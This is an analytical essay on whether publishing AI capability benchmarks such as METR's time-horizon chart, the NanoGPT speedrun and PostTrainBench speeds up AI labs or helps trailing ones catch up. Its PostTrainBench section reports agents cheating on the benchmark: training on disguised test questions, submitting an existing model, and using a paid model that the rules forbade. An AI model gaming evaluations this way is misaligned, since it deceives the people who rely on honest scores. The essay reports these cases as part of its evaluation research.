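In July 2023 METR was still a team called ARC Evals, and it was cautious about what it released. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had helped to start the team, argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that it should share much more. He wanted it to share its tasks, results and impressions of what agents do well and badly, and even small improvements in agent design if it could not separate them from the results. He accepted that this would draw some money and effort into AI, but his "wild guess" was that the benefits would be five to ten times as large as the harms.

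The benefits come from better decisions. A developer that underestimates its model will spend too little on guarding it, or will rely on precautions that fail, for example because the model can tell a test from real use. Governments also respond to evidence of dangerous abilities. Christiano thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of per cent.

He expected publication to do little harm, partly because outsiders would learn the most from it. People who work with language models already have a good sense of what the models can do, so they would learn little from published results. The companies most eager to scale up AI were also spending so heavily that more enthusiasm would add little.

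His other argument was that investment made early slows growth later, because it uses up the easy improvements and leaves less room to increase spending. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day later on, and he considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much more valuable the later time is. If a day now is worth 1, a later day is worth v, and the speed-up gives back c days, then

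net value = c × v − 1.

The trade breaks even when v = 1/c:

| Days given back (c) | Value a later day needs (v) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 5 |
| 0 | no value is enough |

Christiano's central guess was that a day of technical safety work would be worth about twice as much once AI systems were very powerful, which is the break-even point for the trade. He expected the value of time for policymaking to rise faster, so he leaned towards calling the trade positive.

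### How the argument has held up

Growth has shown little sign of slowing as a result of the earlier investment. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) describes AI companies' revenue growth in 2025 as surprisingly robust and its acceleration in 2026 as astonishing. One explanation it considers is that coding agents became good enough in late 2025 to set off a burst of demand, which may soon fade. Similarly, after ChatGPT launched, OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then only threefold in 2024. A burst followed by slower growth would fit Christiano's argument, but revenue is an indirect measure of technical progress, and nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without the earlier spending.

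Christiano's reasoning also implies that faster progress on agents should now be offset by less of a slowdown later. Speeding up everything by a day brings powerful AI exactly one day closer, so the offsetting slowdown averages zero across all kinds of progress. It occurs only in neglected areas, because investment in them can still grow easily later. Agents looked like such an area when Christiano was writing, but by 2026 they were driving the companies' revenue, which weakened this part of his case.

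People who work with AI may also know less about what it can do than it seemed in 2023. In a later randomised trial by METR, AI tools slowed open-source software developers down by about 20% on average, and the developers badly misjudged the effect, METR's David Rein said in AXRP's *47*, a podcast episode recorded in September 2025. Rein added that METR's own staff disagree about how good current systems are. Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her January 2026 forecasts for software had proved much too conservative within weeks. None of these people was running a frontier laboratory, which has its own tests and sees its models before anyone else. But if daily use can mislead experienced developers, the laboratories may also learn something from a good public measurement.

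The chart has reached people in power, as Christiano hoped such information would. According to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, it was the main input to the timeline in AI 2027, a forecast of very rapid AI progress that millions of people, including the US Vice President, have read, watched or heard. The post also expresses concern that such forecasts have spread more confidence than the evidence supports.

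Benchmark results can reach politicians without changing policy. *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* (Guthmann, 2026) asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum to weigh the benefits of benchmarks, such as better forecasts and tools for verifying treaties, against faster AI development. Michael Dickens replied that people with power ignore benchmark warnings. As an example, he said that Anthropic and OpenAI had released their latest models despite finding that they might cross thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction. He also guessed that politicians pay more attention to obvious abilities, such as writing good code, than to scores. If he is right, Christiano's ratio of five or ten to one is too high, because much of the benefit was supposed to come from policy.

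Christiano was also relaxed about agents because he considered them an unusually safe kind of AI. The agents of 2023 broke a job into steps that people could read, and a language model proposed each step by predicting what a person would approve of. He saw most of the danger in training a whole system directly on results. Laboratories have since used reinforcement learning to train agents on long tasks, which is much closer to the method that worried him. A chart that encourages longer horizons therefore may not encourage the safer design he had in mind.

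All of this concerns the speed of AI development, and Christiano did not discuss which companies would gain most. If he is right that the best-informed people learn least from published results, a trailing laboratory may learn more than the leader, which could narrow the gap between them. However, METR's chart would mainly show the trailing laboratory how far behind it is.

### A measure that some would rather laboratories ignored

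One LessWrong user found METR's measurements very helpful for judging how soon powerful AI might arrive, but thought them close to the last thing laboratories should optimise. A long horizon means that an agent can act on its own for a long time, and METR's tasks lean towards the skills that AI would need to improve itself. The user accepted that laboratories can run similar tests in private, but worried that a famous public number gives them something to compete on.

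A METR researcher, answering in a personal capacity, wrote that companies already believe in AI that improves itself and openly aim for it, while the public does not know that it could be technically feasible within a few years. The researcher argued that publishing the trend tells the public what the companies already think and helps people who advise policymakers or write company safety policies. The researcher conceded that it is hard to draw attention to time horizons amid intense hype without adding to it, but thought the benefits were much larger.

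There is good evidence that companies were already aiming at self-improvement. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a statement that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that each is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Rein's account of how METR chose its tasks also suggests that the companies influenced the chart before it could influence them. He says METR concentrated on software because the skill matters for the risks it studies, because a computer can score the results, and because AI developers were already focusing on it.

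METR made several choices to reduce the pressure its chart puts on companies. It does not colour the models on the chart by company, publishes no leaderboard, discusses risks alongside the results, and keeps many tasks private, though mostly to stop models from learning the answers. These measures have a limited effect because each point on the chart is labelled with a model's name, so a journalist or a rival company can easily turn the results into a ranking.

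The trend line may do more to keep the chart from being a race between companies. As Rein explained, METR fits it only to the best model available at each time. A company that moves from six months behind the leader to three months behind does not affect the line.

The METR researcher also considered publishing less often, publicising the results less or deliberately making a worse benchmark. The researcher found none of these options appealing in the current environment but did not rule them out for the future.

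A commenter who wrote as an employee of a frontier laboratory thought the discussion overestimated how much laboratories care about benchmarks. The commenter argued that these companies earn billions and have hundreds of millions of users, and that a normal user choosing between models does not know the scores. The commenter added that their company had reasons to care about long tasks and AI R&D, and had said so openly, but that METR's benchmark had "nothing to do with it".

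One employee may not know what every team is aiming at, and no company likes to admit that it chases scores, but others in the industry have said similar things. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta tries to guide its work by what people value in its products, and that many benchmarks are easy to game and cover uses that ordinary people don't have (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Commercial demand could also produce most of what the objector feared, even without METR. Customers pay for agents that can finish long programming jobs, and a laboratory that serves them will lengthen its models' horizons. *How to game the METR plot* notes that most of the tasks between about 1.5 and 3.5 hours in METR's main task set are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, and that OpenAI has openly trained its Codex models for both. It doesn't accuse the laboratories of doing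 this for the chart, and says they probably have other incentives.

### Three signs that the chart was steering companies

The METR researcher replied that if the chart's main effect were more investment in self-improving AI, they would expect companies to ask METR how to make their models better agents, business customers to choose models by time horizon, and company roadmaps to include targets such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter.

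There is no public evidence that companies have asked METR for such advice, although they could do so privately. The cooperation METR has announced concerns risk. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR described plans to regularly assess, with the companies' help, whether each one might lose control of its AI systems, and to combine the assessments into a public report on the industry.

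Laboratories can also hire people who know how to measure agents. Thomas Kwa, who co-led the time-horizon study, has left METR for OpenAI. In September 2026 he shared OpenAI's report on how AI is speeding up its research, so he may still be working on measurement. Any help his expertise gives OpenAI in building better agents comes from hiring him, and its rivals don't share it.

No business customer is known to have signed a contract because of a model's time horizon. Purchases are also hard to interpret as evidence of the chart's influence. Epoch AI dates the surge in demand for coding agents to around the release of Claude Opus 4.5, which also had one of the longest horizons measured up to then. A customer who tried several agents and bought the most useful one would often have chosen the model that METR rated highest, without having seen the chart.

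No frontier laboratory has publicly committed to reaching a time horizon of a certain number of hours by a certain date. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but it describes that goal by the role AI would fill. By October 2026, however, OpenAI was using human working time as a scale for its own progress, grouping its agents' results on internal research tasks by how long a person would need. METR may have inspired this, but OpenAI could also have arrived at the scale independently, since it is a natural one for a manager deciding what to delegate.

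People inside the laboratories know the chart. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, wrote in early 2026 that exponential improvement was most visible in "the famous 'METR graph'", though he also saw it in many other measures, including revenue. The introduction to *The most important graph in AI right now*, an interview with METR's chief executive Beth Barnes, describes companies as wanting to harness the trend as much as possible. That describes interest in the ability the chart measures, and a company can want agents that work for longer without caring where METR places them.

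On this test, the chart's influence on companies looks limited so far. Two of the three signs are missing from the public record, and the third is present only in a weaker form. But the test would miss a laboratory that followed the chart quietly. It was also designed to detect a large effect on the whole industry, so it would not show whether one trailing company had reorganised its work to catch up.

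### Investors' use of the chart

An essay posted on LessWrong in 2026 argues that the chart speeds up AI even if no laboratory trains for it, because investors and suppliers can act on it more easily than the public can. Its author had written one of METR's tasks and had become less proud of it.

The strongest evidence comes from Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of Sequoia, one of the best-known venture capital firms. In January 2026 they wrote that the performance of agents on long tasks was the one exponential curve to bet on. They extended METR's trend, which has a doubling time of about seven months, and estimated that by 2028 agents would reliably do work that takes an expert a day, by 2034 a year's work, and by 2037 a century's.

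The extrapolation adds a lot to what the chart shows. METR's headline figure is the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time, which few people would call reliable. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.6 passed a working day in February 2026, weeks after the post. The later dates assume that the same trend continues for more than a decade, although METR's longest tasks at the time took people a few days at most. Rein, by contrast, called good forecasting "really, really hard" and warned that the trend may depend on spending that cannot keep growing.

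The essay also reviews press coverage of the chart. In The New York Times, Kevin Roose reported that techno-optimists had seized on it as a sign that human-level AI was near, while people worried about safety saw it as a sign of catastrophe. In The Atlantic, Rogé Karma used it as evidence that investment in AI was not simply a bubble. The essay concludes that the most widely read articles did not emphasise safety more than other writing about AI does, but acknowledges that this was far from a complete survey.

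Sequoia's post is good evidence that investors use the chart to explain their investments, but weaker evidence that the chart caused them. By January 2026 investors could also see that sales of coding agents were growing rapidly, which should matter more to them than a benchmark. The author argues that the post moved other firms' money because venture capitalists follow one another, which is plausible but doesn't show how much money moved.

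It is also unclear who would receive the money. A fund that believes in the whole curve might back a leading laboratory, a trailing one or a start-up that builds products on other companies' models, and nothing in Sequoia's argument favours companies that are behind. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, Nick Laing listed incentives to invest separately from competition to top a ranking. Investment can speed up every company without changing their order or the distances between them.

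A commenter on the essay objected that the chart could not have affected the models up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because they came out before it did. Rein's history of the project strengthens this objection. Ben West of METR drew the first version of the graph in December 2024, using only that year's models, and found a doubling time of about four months. The slower seven-month figure came from adding older models. The faster pace had therefore begun before anyone outside METR could have reacted to the chart. It continued afterwards, and publication may have helped to sustain it, but the pace did not change suddenly in March 2025, when the chart was published.

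The same commenter argued, less convincingly, that the trend resembles a law of physics because it follows from the amount of computing and data used in training, whatever anyone wants. Someone has to pay for the computing, and Rein himself regards the trend as an economic result of firms competing to train better models. If people keep paying because of the chart, it can help make its own forecast come true.

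The essay praises most of METR's other work and proposes favouring evaluations that imply how AI should be built, not stopping all measurement. For instance, a test of whether people can monitor a model's reasoning gives companies a reason to make that reasoning easier to monitor. If laboratories do chase public scores, a score like this would at least push them to make their models safer. METR's company risk assessments partly do this, but they also require measuring what the models can do.

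### The comparison with Moore's law

People often call METR's trend a Moore's law for AI agents, and the essay treats the comparison as a warning. Gordon Moore, who predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate, had a stake in the industry as a founder of a chip company. Carver Mead, the engineer who coined the term "Moore's law", said in a 1992 talk that it was really about human activity and what people are allowed to believe. In 2000 Moore described it as something of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Companies knew they would fall behind if they moved more slowly than the curve, so they all invested enough to keep up.

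From the 1990s until 2016, the chip industry also wrote down the expected pace in a roadmap, which was at first American and later international. It set out how small the features on a chip should be each year, up to fifteen years ahead. It listed what each stage of manufacturing would have to achieve by each date, and marked the problems that nobody yet knew how to solve.

These dates were valuable because no company makes an advanced chip alone. A firm that builds machines for printing circuits takes years to develop a new machine, and wants to know that the materials, testing equipment and customers will be ready at the same time. A shared date let rivals and their suppliers invest in the next generation together. The METR researcher acknowledged that planning for the next generation probably sped up the semiconductor industry, but thought it much harder to plan this way with time horizons.

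The lack of precision is one obstacle. A company that wanted a 16-hour horizon could try to calculate when the trend would take it there from the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The answer depends on where the model's true horizon lies within the 95% interval that METR (2026) gives:

| True horizon of Opus 4.5 | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
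| 1 hour 49 minutes | December 2026 | September 2027 |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | June 2026 | November 2026 |
| 20 hours 25 minutes | already there | already there |

The central estimate and the faster trend give June 2026, so the researcher's example of 16 hours by the second quarter was a realistic target for a company keeping up with the frontier. But the company could not have known whether it had already reached the target or was still more than a year away. Unlike a chipmaker, which can measure the features on its chip, it would also have had trouble confirming success, because by May 2026 METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

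A horizon also gives engineers little guidance about what to do next. The chip roadmap divided the goal of a smaller feature size into separate problems for people working on light sources, materials and testing. A 16-hour horizon does not divide into such problems, and the chart does not help a laboratory choose between the ways it could get there, such as a larger model, more reinforcement learning, a better scaffold or training tasks similar to METR's. AI laboratories need chips and data centres years in advance, but they order these by computing power, and their suppliers are not waiting for models to reach a certain horizon.

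Both cases involve the pressure that Moore described. A laboratory that sees horizons doubling every four months can assume that its rivals will keep to that pace, and may spend more for fear of falling behind. This pressure doesn't require an exact target, and it acts on leaders and followers alike. It did not keep chip companies level, though they could all read the same roadmap. The cost of factories rose with each generation, and one company after another found it could not afford to make the most advanced chips, until only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were still making them.

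## The NanoGPT speedrun: a public record whose methods spread between laboratories

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Every record comes with its code, so anyone can copy the method, whereas METR's chart gives engineers little idea of what to do next. At least two rival laboratories have trained large models with Muon, an algorithm that came out of the contest.

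### The contest

Entrants train a model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss, a measure of prediction error, falls to 3.28. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that came next. At 3.28, the typical p is e^−3.28, or about 3.8%, as if the model were guessing among 27 equally likely options. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's own description, traces this target to a remake of OpenAI's GPT-2 by the researcher Andrej Karpathy and reports that the remake took 45 minutes to reach it.

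Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, set few rules. In November 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *RWKV-7*, a model could have at most 124 million active parameters, and entrants could change only the batch size in the data pipelines. Anything else was allowed. Jordan invited record-holders to publish their methods and offered to help publicise them.

METR classified the first 77 records in April 2026. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a factor of 31. METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from:

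| Origin of the idea | Combined speed-up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | 6.7 times | A faster library for attention, the step in which a model relates words to one another |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0 times | Shortcuts between layers, borrowed from image models |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6 times | Muon |

The speed-ups multiply, and 6.7 × 3.0 × 1.6 is about 32, which matches the total apart from rounding. On a logarithmic scale, imported ideas account for over half of the gain and inventions for about a seventh. The first 20 records mostly brought known research into a small public program, and Muon was the only invention among them. A third of the later records introduced something new.

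Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. All four agents were custom systems built by start-ups, and each record cut the time by 0.5% to 1.3%. One agent, Station, found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated the four contributions as shallow to moderate but considered them similar to recent human ones. METR doesn't know how many failed attempts came before them or how closely people directed the agents.

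### The record since March 2026

The time kept falling slowly until the autumn, when it collapsed:

| Announced | Time | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | Three Yale students |
| September 2026 | 76 seconds | Caiyun, a Chinese AI company |
| October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | Herman Brunborg |

The students saved 0.6 seconds after dozens of failed experiments, according to djdumpling's *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026). Caiyun's records used two designs that its team had already published at a leading conference, and the code is now in the contest's repository, according to the Chinese news item *彩云科技* from TMTPost. Wang (2026) credited another company, Recursive, with a time of 77.34 seconds in June, but Brunborg's list of records doesn't include it.

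*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes how the last record works. While the graphics chips train the model, the machine's ordinary processors, which had been almost idle, build a table of which words follow each short phrase in 37 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or piece of a word). The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On a few rare passages, including one from *The Merchant of Venice*, the loss is 0.03 to 0.19 with hints and 3.4 to 4.6 without. Most of the gain, however, comes from stock phrases and other routine text.

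The previous record was 39.9 seconds, so this is a sixfold improvement. Part of the gain comes from looking text up instead of learning it, so the result does not mean that a laboratory could train any model six times faster.

### What Muon does

Muon is an optimizer, a rule for adjusting a model's weights during training. Most of the weights are in large tables of numbers called matrices. For each matrix, training produces a gradient, a second matrix that shows how to change each weight to reduce the model's error. Muon averages the recent gradients, evens out the result and uses it to update the weights.

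An update to a weight matrix combines independent directions, each with its own strength. In an ordinary update, a few directions can be much stronger than the rest, and the model learns mostly from those. Muon is unusual because it keeps all the directions but makes their strengths roughly equal, so the model also learns from the weak ones.

Calculating the directions exactly would be too slow. Muon instead scales the matrix down and applies the same formula five times:

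X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

Each strength s then changes by the matching rule, s ← 3.4445 s − 4.7750 s³ + 2.0315 s⁵. A gradient with two directions, one ten times as strong as the other, shows the effect:

| Rounds | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.338 |
| 2 | 1.109 | 0.989 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.710 |
| 5 | 0.702 | 0.709 |

The strengths do not settle at exactly 1, but Jordan's team found that this hardly matters. In the speedrun, Muon needed about two-thirds as much text as Adam, the usual optimizer, to reach the same result. It also used less memory and added less than 2% to the running time.

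### From the speedrun to Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5

Muon set its first speedrun record in October 2024. By February 2025 Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, had written a paper on using it for large models. Jianlin Su, who co-wrote that paper, had already written about the method in a 2024 blog post, cited in *Muon* (2025), a study of the method's trade-offs.

Moonshot trained Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. According to *MuonAll* (2025), the company modified Muon by adding weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and adjusting the size of the updates for each group of parameters. Moonshot concluded that Muon could replace AdamW, the standard version of Adam, in large-scale training. *MuonAll* also summarises a separate comparison on models with up to several billion parameters, in which Muon reached a given loss sooner on the same number of chips and needed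 fewer tokens.

Moonshot then used Muon for Kimi K2, and its Chinese rival Z.ai used it for GLM-4.5. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that by September 2026 developers were increasingly using Muon to pretrain language models.

A laboratory can copy Muon's formula, but to get the full benefit it has to work out for itself how to keep chips from repeating each other's calculations. *Dion* (2025), which proposes an alternative optimizer, estimates that Muon would in theory add only 0.5% to the computing for a model the size of Meta's Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters. That figure assumes no repeated calculations, but Moonshot's 2025 version could not avoid them.

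### AI agents on the speedrun

Researchers have also turned the contest into tests for agents. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) contains 19 tasks made from past records. An agent receives the code of one record and has to match the next, with or without hints, which range from pseudocode to a description in the style of a research paper. In June 2025 the best agents struggled even with detailed hints.

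A year later, agents were setting records. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect gave two agents about two weeks on a newer track of the contest, where the model and data are fixed and entrants change only the optimizer and related settings to reach the target in as few training steps as possible. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, reached it in 2,930 steps and Codex, running GPT-5.5, in 2,950, both beating the human record of 2,990. The agents used about 14,000 hours of chip time over some 10,000 training runs, and people intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

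The agents were good at tuning and combining methods but depended on other people's ideas. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. Claude's best result used Contra-Muon, a variant it found among the contest's public proposals after Prime Intellect restarted the agent.

The company then ran 18 models on the same track, 153 runs in all. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* measures how much of the distance each one covered between the baseline of 3,290 steps and the human record, which had by then fallen to 2,600. These are some of the best runs:

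| Model | Developer | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Distance covered | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | OpenAI | 3,100 | 3,058 | 33.6% | 3.4 |

Kimi K3 finished ahead of OpenAI's models and close to Opus 5, but well behind Fable 5, which ran for much longer. Results after 24 hours give no sign that Moonshot or OpenAI was gaining on Anthropic. Anthropic's result improved by 135 steps from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, Moonshot's by about 110 from Kimi K2.7 to K3, and OpenAI's by 74 from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is rough because the releases were not evenly spaced and a single run can be lucky.

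At least one frontier company uses the speedrun as a test. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* says that OpenAI reports results on the original track, using one H100 for less than a day. This test is probably the small training task among OpenAI's tests of self-improvement. Its use suggests that OpenAI finds the speedrun useful for measuring its models, but not that OpenAI trains them to do well on it.

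### Sharing a target and sharing solutions

The speedrun gives laboratories both a shared target and the methods for reaching it, so it is hard to tell which of the two accounts for its influence. Moonshot and Z.ai could use Muon without entering the contest or caring about its record, because the algorithm was public. If Jordan had announced only that training now took 24.9 minutes, rivals would have learned that a better method existed but would have had to find it themselves.

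The speedrun still mattered earlier on, because it gave Jordan and the other contributors a reason to make Muon fast and a standard task on which to show that it worked. But Muon's developers had already worked out many of the details in a similar contest for image recognition, and the idea of evening out the gradient with a quick approximation came from a draft paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse. Without the speedrun, the theory would have existed, but a version ready for language models might have taken longer.

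Prime Intellect's experiment also suggests that shared solutions matter. The agents had the same target throughout, but they beat the human record only when they could build on other people's methods. The comparison is imperfect because the rule requiring new ideas also stopped the agents from combining old ones. Still, it is a reason not to expect methods to spread in the same way from MLE-bench or RE-Bench, which provide the scoring but let entrants keep their methods private.

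Muon's spread fits the first two premises of the convergence claim better than most cases do, because the contest led people to work on a new method and rival laboratories adopted it. The evidence that Muon helps trailing laboratories catch up is weaker. The two known adopters are Chinese companies that trail the American leaders, as the premise would predict, but the leaders can read the same code and need not announce that they use it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* called the contest famous enough that competent organisations should already know about it. Muon helps the followers more only if the leaders already had something as good, and outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

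One optimizer is also a small part of frontier training, which depends on data, chips, reinforcement learning and much else. Most of the contest's other methods have spread less visibly. Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), said in January 2026 that many improvements to nanochat, his own open project, came from the speedrun's code. They helped him beat GPT-2's original score for about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019, but nanochat is also a small model rather than a frontier one.

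Some of the contest's tricks have no obvious use elsewhere. One record adjusted a limit to match the documents in the contest's dataset, and another ruled out impossible continuations while the model was being scored. Jordan agreed in 2024 that some methods were unlikely to scale. But he also used the whole recipe, scaled up, to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters that matched the GPT-2 of that size on a test of common sense. This cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's baseline. METR warns that training a model with 124 million parameters probably differs greatly from training one with more than 100 billion. Muon did work at a larger scale, but only after Moonshot had adapted it to a model about 130 times the size of the speedrun's.

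## PostTrainBench: from published test to launch-post score and training material

The NanoGPT speedrun concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a passage but often fails to answer a question properly. Post-training turns the base model into a useful assistant. Developers may use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, or reinforcement learning.

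PostTrainBench tests whether an agent can do this work alone. Researchers in Tübingen and at Thoughtful Lab published it in March 2026. Several companies have since quoted scores on it when launching models. By November, a team that included ByteDance researchers was training agents on similar tasks.

### Ten hours, one chip and a base model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a small base model, a target benchmark, one H100 chip, internet access and ten hours, but no starting code or training data. Its 28 tasks pair each of four base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) with each of seven benchmarks. The agent may train the model using any data and method, but it may not train on the test questions, change the scoring program or submit a different model.

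In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma 3 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The base model solved none of 20 problems in a first check. The agent found training data on the web, wrote a filter to remove anything resembling the test, and started training on about 203,000 examples. This was far too many, and the job hit a time limit after more than five hours. With four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and produced a model that solved 28.7% of the problems. A final round with 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%. Model use for the whole run cost $4.62.

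The table shows average percentage scores across the four base models in March 2026. The last column shows scores for the finished models that the developers themselves released.

| Target benchmark | Base models | After training by Opus 4.6 | Official versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software tools) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
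| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench-Easy (medical advice) | 9.5 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| ArenaHard-Writing (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Each benchmark's weight is proportional to

1 / (official score − base score),

so a benchmark on which post-training usually adds little counts for more per point. Closing the whole distance between the base and official scores is therefore worth the same on every benchmark, (51.1 − 7.5) / 7, or about 6.2 points of the final average. Opus 4.6 closed 89% of the distance on tool calling, which earned it about 5.5 points. That was roughly a third of its total gain, from one benchmark of the seven.

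### How much of the score is formatting

Opus 4.6 was the best agent in the March paper. In the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also called *PostTrainBench*, the best agent scored 27.9%, still far below 51.1%.

Low scores on PostTrainBench are easier to improve than high ones. Base models can often answer a question correctly but not in the required format, and on GPQA they scored 8.5%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Rank and colleagues raised the base models' average from 7.5% to 18.1% without any training, by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. That covers most of the gap to Opus 4.6's 23.2%. The team expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. Going further would probably require learning from stronger models, reinforcement learning or new methods.

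Agents did beat the official versions on a few narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 to score 89% on tool calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Google was building a model for conversation, coding, many languages and other uses, whereas the agent only had to raise one benchmark score. The result shows that the agent can improve a single measure, which is useful in AI R&D but is not the same as producing a good general assistant.

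All the agents also relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, always as a later stage. Between attempts, agents usually changed the data and settings but seldom the approach.

### Cheating and the later versions

Some agents raised their scores illegitimately. They trained on test questions, sometimes disguising the copies, or built training data around particular test failures. One submitted an existing finished model after its own training attempts failed. Another used a paid model to write training data even though it had earlier noted that the rules forbade this. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's working memory during the long session.

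A language model judge checks every run for such violations, and a disqualified run receives the base model's score. Among the agents added in a later round of testing, the judge flagged 23 cases of training on test material, 12 of them in Opus 4.6's 84 runs. Rank and colleagues see a connection between ability and rule-breaking, because the best agent also broke the rules most often. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a counterexample, since it came second overall and had no violations.

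The team released version 1.1 in July 2026 to make the test harder to cheat, and version 1.2 in September came with rules for a judge that checks how agents use paid models. An agent may still run a larger model on its own machine and train the small model on the larger one's answers, a practice called distillation.

Stricter rules can lower a score even when the model hasn't changed, so results from different versions of the benchmark are not fully comparable. The effect may be small for models that rarely cheat. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.6% in the March paper and 22.0% in a comparison published in November, while GPT-5.4 went from 20.2% to 19.0%.

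### Scores from companies and scores from the test's authors

Z.ai, Moonshot, Tencent, MiniMax and Google have quoted PostTrainBench scores when launching models. PostTrainBench has been adopted more widely than PaperBench, and cost may be one reason. Rank and colleagues estimate that running all 28 tasks costs up to $840 for chip time, plus $35 to $910 for model use with most agents. A run of PaperBench with o1 cost several times as much.

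OpenAI uses the test for a different purpose, as one of its checks for AI self-improvement. It ran its shortened version, PostTrainBench Lite, on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. This version has 12 tasks, allows five hours for each, and leaves out Gemma 3 and the benchmarks for science, writing and medical advice. Its score, from 0 to 1, measures how much of the gap between the base and official scores the agent has closed. OpenAI found that the GPT-5.6 models were better than GPT-5.5 at choosing data and running experiments, but often relied on a narrow set of strategies. When allowed to reason for longer, they sometimes fitted the model they were training too closely to the evaluation, which OpenAI called "a poor research decision".

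Companies that test their own models can report higher scores than the models would get under the benchmark authors' conditions. MiniMax M3 is the only model ranked on the *PostTrainBench* page of LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, and its score of 37.1% is the company's own figure. In March, Rank and colleagues had measured 9.5% for MiniMax M2.5, barely above the untrained models. M3 may well be much better, but a company running its own test can also choose the scaffold, which can change the score considerably. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's Codex and 7.7% in OpenCode, a scaffold that works with many companies' models. Epoch AI therefore takes its figures from the authors' public leaderboard and shows the scaffold used for each score.

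*TrainExplorer* (November 2026), which has co-authors at Alibaba, compares newer models. Most of its figures match the official version 1.1 results quoted by other researchers, where the two overlap. The table shows the paper's figures beside the March results for the same companies.

| Developer | March 2026 | November 2026 comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 21.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 36.2 | +14.8 |
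| Anthropic | Opus 4.6: 23.2 | Opus 4.8: 32.9 | +9.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5: 10.3 | Kimi K3: 32.0 | +21.7 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5: 13.9 | GLM-5.2: 31.7 | +17.8 |

The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 points in March and by 4.3 in the later comparison. Of the benchmark results discussed so far, this narrowing gap is the closest to what the catch-up premise would lead us to expect, but other explanations are at least as likely. Kimi and GLM ran in OpenCode in March and in Anthropic's Claude Code later, and changing the scaffold can shift a score by more than ten points. Both models also started with low scores, which better formatting can raise quickly. The November table also leaves out Claude Fable 5, a stronger Anthropic model that the PostTrainBench team has tested.

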